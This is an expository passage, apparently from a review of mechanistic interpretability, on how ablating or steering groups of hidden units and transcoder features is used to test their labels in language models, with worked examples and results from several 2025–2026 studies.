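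Networks aren't always so redundant. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) tested 20 Italian language models with 1,300 units each on grammatical gender agreement. In sentences with an intervening noun of the opposite gender, removing the three most important units lowered average accuracy to between 52 and 56 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

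Later layers can also compensate for a removal, even if no other unit was making the same contribution beforehand. Suppose that $h_1$ and $h_2$ both equal $s$, that a later unit computes $b = h_2 - h_1$, and that the output is $y = h_1 + b$. Normally $b$ is 0 and the whole output comes from $h_1$. If we set $h_1$ to zero, $b$ becomes $s$ and the output stays the same. Before the removal, $b$ never varied, so its correlations were undefined and a correlation profile couldn't have identified it as a backup. Holding $b$ at 0 while removing $h_1$ reveals the compensation, because the output then falls to zero.

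Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work on self-repair by McGrath and colleagues and uses the idea to explain some of its removal results. In that study, disabling random units lowered accuracy by less than 1 per cent. Self-repair shouldn't be the default explanation for such small losses, though, because the task may not depend on those units.

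### When removal does too much damage

Removal can also cause damage unrelated to the information a unit carries. Suppose $h$ is always 5 and a later ReLU unit computes $\max(0, h + x - 4)$, where $x$ lies between −1 and 1. Normally the later unit's activity is $1 + x$, so it passes on $x$. If we set $h$ to zero, the sum is always negative and the later unit is never active. The network loses $x$, although $h$ contained no information about it. Fixing $h$ at its average of 5 would change nothing. In Yavuz's experiment on capital cities, zeroing similarly had a large effect and using averages had none.

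Morcos and colleagues found that fixing feature maps at their averages did significantly more damage than fixing them at zero in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Amjad and colleagues also usually set units to zero, but they report a few cases in which averages did slightly less damage. A likely reason for the first result is that ReLU units are often inactive. If a unit has an activity of 10 on one image in ten and 0 on the rest, later layers usually receive 0 from it and never receive its average, 1.

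For sigmoid units, there is a stronger argument for replacing a removed unit's output with its average instead of zero. Sign alignment treats a sigmoid unit and its mirror image, $h' = 1 - h$, as equivalent, because the unit's contribution to the next layer, $wh$, can be rewritten as $w - wh'$. Setting $h$ to zero makes this contribution 0, while setting $h'$ to zero makes it $w$, so the unit's measured importance would depend on which of the two equivalent versions training happened to produce. With averages, the contribution is $w\bar h$ in both versions, so a removal test of Watanabe's groups should not set their units to zero.

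Setting each unit in a group to its average activity can still produce a combination of activities that no input would. An experimenter can avoid this within the group by giving all its units the activities they had on another randomly chosen image. But the units outside the group still respond to the original image, so the problem remains for the network as a whole.

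## How are groups of units described in language models?

A correlation profile only makes sense if every input and output dimension keeps its meaning from one example to the next. Image inputs meet this condition because each dimension always represents the same pixel position. But the fifth token a language model receives may be "Dallas" in one text and "of" in another, so a unit's correlation with the fifth position would mix unrelated words. Correlating the unit with the presence of each possible token would avoid this mixing, but it would ignore word order, and many tokens are too rare for a reliable estimate. The correlations with outputs would also be hard to read, because the model scores each of tens of thousands of tokens.

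Most hidden units in a language model are in layers called MLPs, which process each token separately, so a unit has a separate activity at every token of a text. Attention layers carry information between tokens.

### What takes the place of the profile

In language models, researchers usually replace a unit's input correlations with the texts in which it is most active, and its output correlations with the tokens it promotes or suppresses through the unembedding. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these two kinds of evidence. The texts show an association, as Watanabe's input correlations do. The token list depends on weights, so a unit with no outgoing weights promotes no tokens, even if its activity follows the answer perfectly. But the list covers only the direct path to the output, not effects through later layers.

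In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that both descriptions have a "locality bias", meaning that they describe a unit by what happens at the token where it is active. To measure the problem, they took 128 units from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and used gradients to trace each unit's activity back to earlier tokens. The eight preceding tokens explained the activity well only in the first three layers. For outputs, they identified the first-layer unit that contributed most to each correct next token. More than half of the time, that unit was at an earlier token than the one where the model made the prediction.

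### From hidden units to features

Many researchers now group features instead of hidden units. Features are the directions in activity that sparse autoencoders and similar trained decompositions find. A feature's activity at a given token is the strength of its direction there. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, prefer features because many single units are polysemantic. The usual explanation for polysemantic units is that a model represents more concepts than it has units, so it has to spread each concept over many of them.

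Their decomposition, a cross-layer transcoder, imitates the MLP layers. Feature $i$ reads the model's running list of numbers $x$ at one layer and can add to the output of that layer's MLP and all later ones:

$$a_i = \text{JumpReLU}(e_i\cdot x), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_i a_i\, d_i^{\ell}$$

Here $e_i$ is the direction the feature reads, $d_i^{\ell}$ is what it writes to layer $\ell$, and JumpReLU returns its input above a threshold and zero below it. Training brings $\hat y^{\ell}$ close to the real MLP output while keeping most features at zero.

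The drawback is that features belong to an approximation of the model. In an 18-layer research model, replacing the MLPs with the largest transcoder gave the same next token on only 50 per cent of test prompts, all of which the original model got right with less than 80 per cent confidence. Ameisen and colleagues therefore add a correction for each prompt and hold the attention patterns and normalization divisors at their original values. Their analysis then matches the model's output exactly, but it omits both the effect of features on attention and the route through which entropy neurons act.

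There are still too many features to read one by one. About a hundred are active at each token, and the resulting network of influences, called an attribution graph, often has hundreds of nodes even after pruning. So researchers again need a way to form and describe groups, this time of features rather than units.

### Grouping features by hand

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) grouped features by hand in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's 2024 model. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". They labelled features mainly by the texts that activate them and the tokens they promote, then formed groups such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". They took the links between groups from the attribution graph, where a link's strength is the source feature's activity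 times its weight to the target feature.

There is no fixed rule for grouping features. Ameisen and colleagues, who developed the technique, group them by the texts that activate them, the tokens they promote or their links, depending on the claim they want to illustrate. They tried automatic clustering but found no method that covered all these cases. This flexibility makes it easy to find groups that suit a hypothesis. Lindsey and colleagues reduce this risk by fixing the groups and labels before measuring the effects of an intervention.

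To test the groups, they set the features in one group to a negative multiple of their original activity. Inhibiting the "Dallas" group weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model gave completions that weren't capitals. Then they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

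These experiments intervene on the original model, so they test much more than a correlation could. But this kind of inhibition goes further than removing a feature. Setting a feature with an activity of 5 to −5 moves it twice as far as setting it to 0 would, and to a value that no input could produce, because transcoder features are never negative on real text.

Lindsey and colleagues also found features whose activity would suggest a misleading label. Some features in late layers are active just before a particular token but lower its score. One lowers the score of "Austin" when "Austin" is likely to come next. Its activity would probably correlate positively with that output, like that of the imperfectly cancelling suppressor in the two-unit network. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence.

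They obtained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to publish successes. Labels can also depend on the prompt. For example, one feature in the "Texas" group responds to law and government in Texas, but only the Texas part is relevant to the question about Dallas.

### Automatic groups and random controls

Annotating a graph by hand can take one to two hours. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* replaces the human with a language model, which reads a short description of each feature and sorts the descriptions into groups. In one test, another language model read a group's label and had to pick the one member of the group from ten feature descriptions. It succeeded 80.8 per cent of the time for automatic groups made from the 50 most influential features, compared with 66.6 per cent for human groups and 22.1 per cent for random ones. This comparison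 favours the automatic method, which formed its groups from the same kind of description that the test uses. When the language model instead had to recognize texts that activate the group, it scored 81.7 per cent for automatic groups and 81.8 per cent for human ones.

The automatic method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. Setting these groups to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling them raised it. But on arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture the steps that earlier researchers had found.

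In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) ran each feature on a few variations of a prompt and used fixed rules to group features that responded to the same concept. Varying the prompt helps to distinguish a feature's response to a word from its response to the word's position. On a question about Dallas, one feature seemed to detect the word "is". On the variations it was also active on "the" and "as", and they concluded that it promotes the word "capital". When they added random controls, they found that a lower probability after suppression is weak evidence for a label.

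They then tried to swap answers in Gemma-2 2B by suppressing the groups from one question and amplifying the groups from another. For each swap, they also tried random sets with the same number of features in each layer. The table gives the percentage of swaps in which the model's continuation contained the start of the intended new answer.

| Type of question | Swaps | Labelled groups | Random sets |
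|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8 | 0.7 |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8 | 0.0 |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7 | 7.6 |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9 | 1.1 |

The random sets almost never produced the intended answer, yet in three of the four domains they suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did. The disappearance of "Austin" would therefore be weak evidence that a group represents Texas. Its replacement by "Sacramento" is stronger evidence, because few kinds of damage will produce that answer. Sets of features chosen for their high influence in the graph, with the same total influence as the labelled groups, also did poorly, succeeding in only 4.2 per cent of swaps on state capitals.

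To get these success rates, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of groups for each swap and adjusted the strength when a swap failed. The comparison with random sets is fair because those sets had a similar search, but a single fixed setting would probably succeed less often. With the same search, the groups changed the answer to "Austin" for 40 of 49 questions about other states, compared with 38 when human-made groups supplied the Texas features. The labels are still based on association, because they come from how activity changes across prompts.

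### Groups of units that are active together

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, returned to hidden units and found groups by factorizing their activities. Let $A$ be a matrix with a row for each unit in an MLP layer and a column for each token in a collection of texts. Their method looks for two smaller matrices such that

$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \ge 0$$

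Each column of $Z$ is a group, with a positive or negative weight for each unit, and Shafran and colleagues keep only the largest weights. Each row of $Y$ gives a group's strength at every token. Watanabe and colleagues had applied a similar factorization to the units' profiles, whereas Shafran and colleagues apply it directly to the activities. They also allow negative weights, because the units of many language models can have negative activities.

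The weights solve a problem that Watanabe's groups left open, namely what it means to raise a group whose units push in different directions. If $z_j$ is the weight of unit $j$ in a group and $v_j$ is what that unit writes to the running list, raising the group adds a multiple of

$$f = \sum_j z_j v_j$$

A bystander that is always active with the group may enter $z$, but if its outgoing weights are zero, it adds nothing to $f$. Like correlation profiles, though, the factorization can miss a low-variance signal that later layers depend on, because it is fitted to approximate the activities as a whole, and a separate group for that signal would improve the fit very little.

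A language model labelled each group using the texts in which it was strongest for early layers, and the tokens that $f$ raises or lowers most for later layers. Shafran and colleagues then amplified each group while the model being studied continued the words "I think that", and a judge model scored how well the text expressed the label and how fluent it was. The groups scored higher than features from sparse autoencoders in every layer tested in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2 2B. They often matched or beat difference-in-means, a method that subtracts the average activity on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about a chosen concept.

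In the later layers, this test is partly circular. If a label summarizes the tokens that a group promotes, amplifying the group should produce text about those tokens. The same rule applied to all the methods, so the ranking is still informative, but the scores are weaker evidence of whether the labels describe what the groups normally do. Shafran and colleagues also took each group's best result over seven strengths and both signs. They used fewer than 500 groups per layer, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that large-scale systematic comparisons with sparse autoencoders are still scarce.

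Their best evidence that groups have internal structure comes from the days of the week in GPT-2 Large. Seven groups, one for each day, shared a core of units, and each also had units of its own. Amplifying the core raised the logits of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the units found only in the Monday group raised "Monday" by 2.0 and lowered "Tuesday" by 0.8, which multiplies the odds of "Monday" against "Tuesday" by about 16. The same pattern held for the other days, except that the Thursday units also raised "Wednesday" by 0.6 and the Saturday units raised "Sunday" by 0.7. Ward's method couldn't represent this arrangement directly, because the core belongs to seven groups at once.

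### Correlations within a single prompt

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, group sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-2 2B by the Pearson correlation between their activities over the tokens of one prompt. They link two features in neighbouring layers if this correlation exceeds 0.9. After discarding features that are active on more than 1 per cent of tokens in a large collection of texts, they treat each connected set as a group.

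Two features can easily correlate over so few tokens. If both are active only on the token "China" in a text, with activities of 3 and 40, their correlation over that text is exactly 1, whatever they respond to in other texts. A chain of links can also join features that aren't similar. If linked features in adjacent layers have a correlation of 0.9, the correlation between features two layers apart can be as low as 0.62, and features four layers apart could be negatively correlated.

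Deng and colleagues grouped features by association and first tried to label the groups from existing descriptions of the texts that activate each feature, but these descriptions were often unreliable. None of the groups from prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain, and some groups for the word "beautiful" included features described as being about Scotland. They therefore relied largely on intervention for the labels. For questions about countries, they chose and labelled groups by setting them to zero and looking at the new answers. With the "China" group at zero, the model's top answer for the capital of China changed from "Beijing" to "Madrid", and the next most likely answers were other capitals.

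They tested the labels on differently worded prompts. In each test, they suppressed the groups for the question asked and amplified groups for a different concept, a different relation or both. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model answered the substituted question.

| Task | New concept | New relation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, currencies and languages of countries | 96 | 93 | 90 |
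| Translations of words | 75 | 98 | 64 |
| Changes to verbs, such as past tense | 48 | 23 | 19 |

When Deng and colleagues amplified the group for the verb "sink" and asked for a past tense, the model produced "sought" and "slid", so the group may have represented words beginning with "s". Every attempt to switch the relation to synonym, antonym or past tense failed. The verb groups were also less specific than the translation groups. Removing the verb groups lowered accuracy on questions about countries from 100 to 73 per cent, while removing the translation groups left it at 100.

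Using a whole group worked somewhat better than using only its most influential feature. On the country questions, groups succeeded in 96, 93 and 90 per cent of cases, compared with 83, 83 and 75 per cent for single features. A person also has to choose the groups and sometimes combine them, and the best way to do this differed between tasks.

### Groups with similar gradients

ADAG, the method of Arora and colleagues, comes closest to a causal version of Watanabe's profile. They apply it to raw hidden units and give each unit two lists for every prompt. If $x_i$ is the list of numbers that represents input token $i$, $h$ is the unit's activity and $y_j$ is the logit of a likely next token, the entries are

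$$\text{input attribution: } x_i\cdot\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \text{output contribution: } h\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial h}$$

In the three-unit example, where $y = h_1 - h_2$, an input with $s = n = 1$ and $e = 0$ gives activities of 2, 1 and 1 and output contributions of 2, −1 and 0. The bystander $h_3$ gets zero and the suppressor $h_2$ gets its correct negative sign, so these lists avoid two of the main faults of correlations. However, Arora and colleagues compute the gradients with many nonlinear steps fixed at their values for the prompt, so the lists are local and may not predict the effect of a large change.

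To group the units, they compare the two lists separately. Let $a$ and $c$ be the cosine similarities of two units' input attributions and output contributions, with negative values set to zero. The units' similarity on a prompt is the harmonic mean

$$S = \frac{2ac}{a+c}$$

and the method averages it over the prompts in which both units matter. If $a = 1$ and $c = 0.2$, the plain average would be 0.6, but $S$ is only 0.33, so units must resemble each other on both sides to join a group. The number of input tokens doesn't give the input side more weight, as the number of pixels did in Watanabe's method. Mirror-image units, which sign alignment would merge, have $S = 0$ because their input attributions point in opposite directions.

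Arora and colleagues compared this rule with Ward's method applied to the joined lists, which is very close to Watanabe's procedure without the alignment. With 64 groups, 12.4 per cent of the pairs grouped by Ward's method had opposite effects on every output, compared with 0.0 per cent for the new rule. Ward's groups were also far more unequal in size, perhaps because the method tends to group units with small entries together. The new rule avoids opposite pairs largely by design, since it gives them a similarity of zero, but the comparison confirms that joining two kinds of evidence into one list can group opposing units in practice.

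On the question about Dallas, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5 per cent. Zeroing most of the 64 groups one at a time had little effect, perhaps because of redundancy or self-repair. But zeroing a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" to 52.7 per cent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1 per cent. Zeroing a group that inhibits southern capitals raised "Austin" to 98.4 per cent.

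In their other experiment, Arora and colleagues compared correlations and interventions for the same groups, which is rare. In the prompt they used, a hurried user has five pills left over, and the model sometimes recommends taking all of them. Across about 150 rewordings, they correlated each group's attribution with how often the model gave harmful advice. They then set each group to zero or doubled it on the original prompt, where 28 per cent of answers were harmful without intervention.

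| Label of the group | Correlation with harmful advice | Harmful answers at zero (%) | Harmful answers when doubled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | −0.70 | 88 | 20 |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | +0.71 | 12 | 90 |
| Urgent medication reminders | −0.41 | 0 | 52 |
| Medication safety deflection | −0.57 | 0 | 38 |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | +0.24 | 56 | 38 |

Interventions on the two groups with the strongest correlations had effects that matched the signs of those correlations. The label "medication safety deflection" and that group's correlation of −0.57 both suggest that it protects against harmful advice, but setting the group to zero eliminated the harmful answers. "Urgent medication reminders" shows the same reversal, and Arora and colleagues suggest that this group supports following instructions in general.

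The reversal doesn't prove that the correlations are spurious. The correlations describe differences between prompts, but setting a group to zero also removes whatever the group contributes equally to all prompts, as in Yavuz's experiment on capital cities. Holding each group at its average over the rewordings would help to show whether the reversal comes from losing this shared contribution or from spurious correlations.
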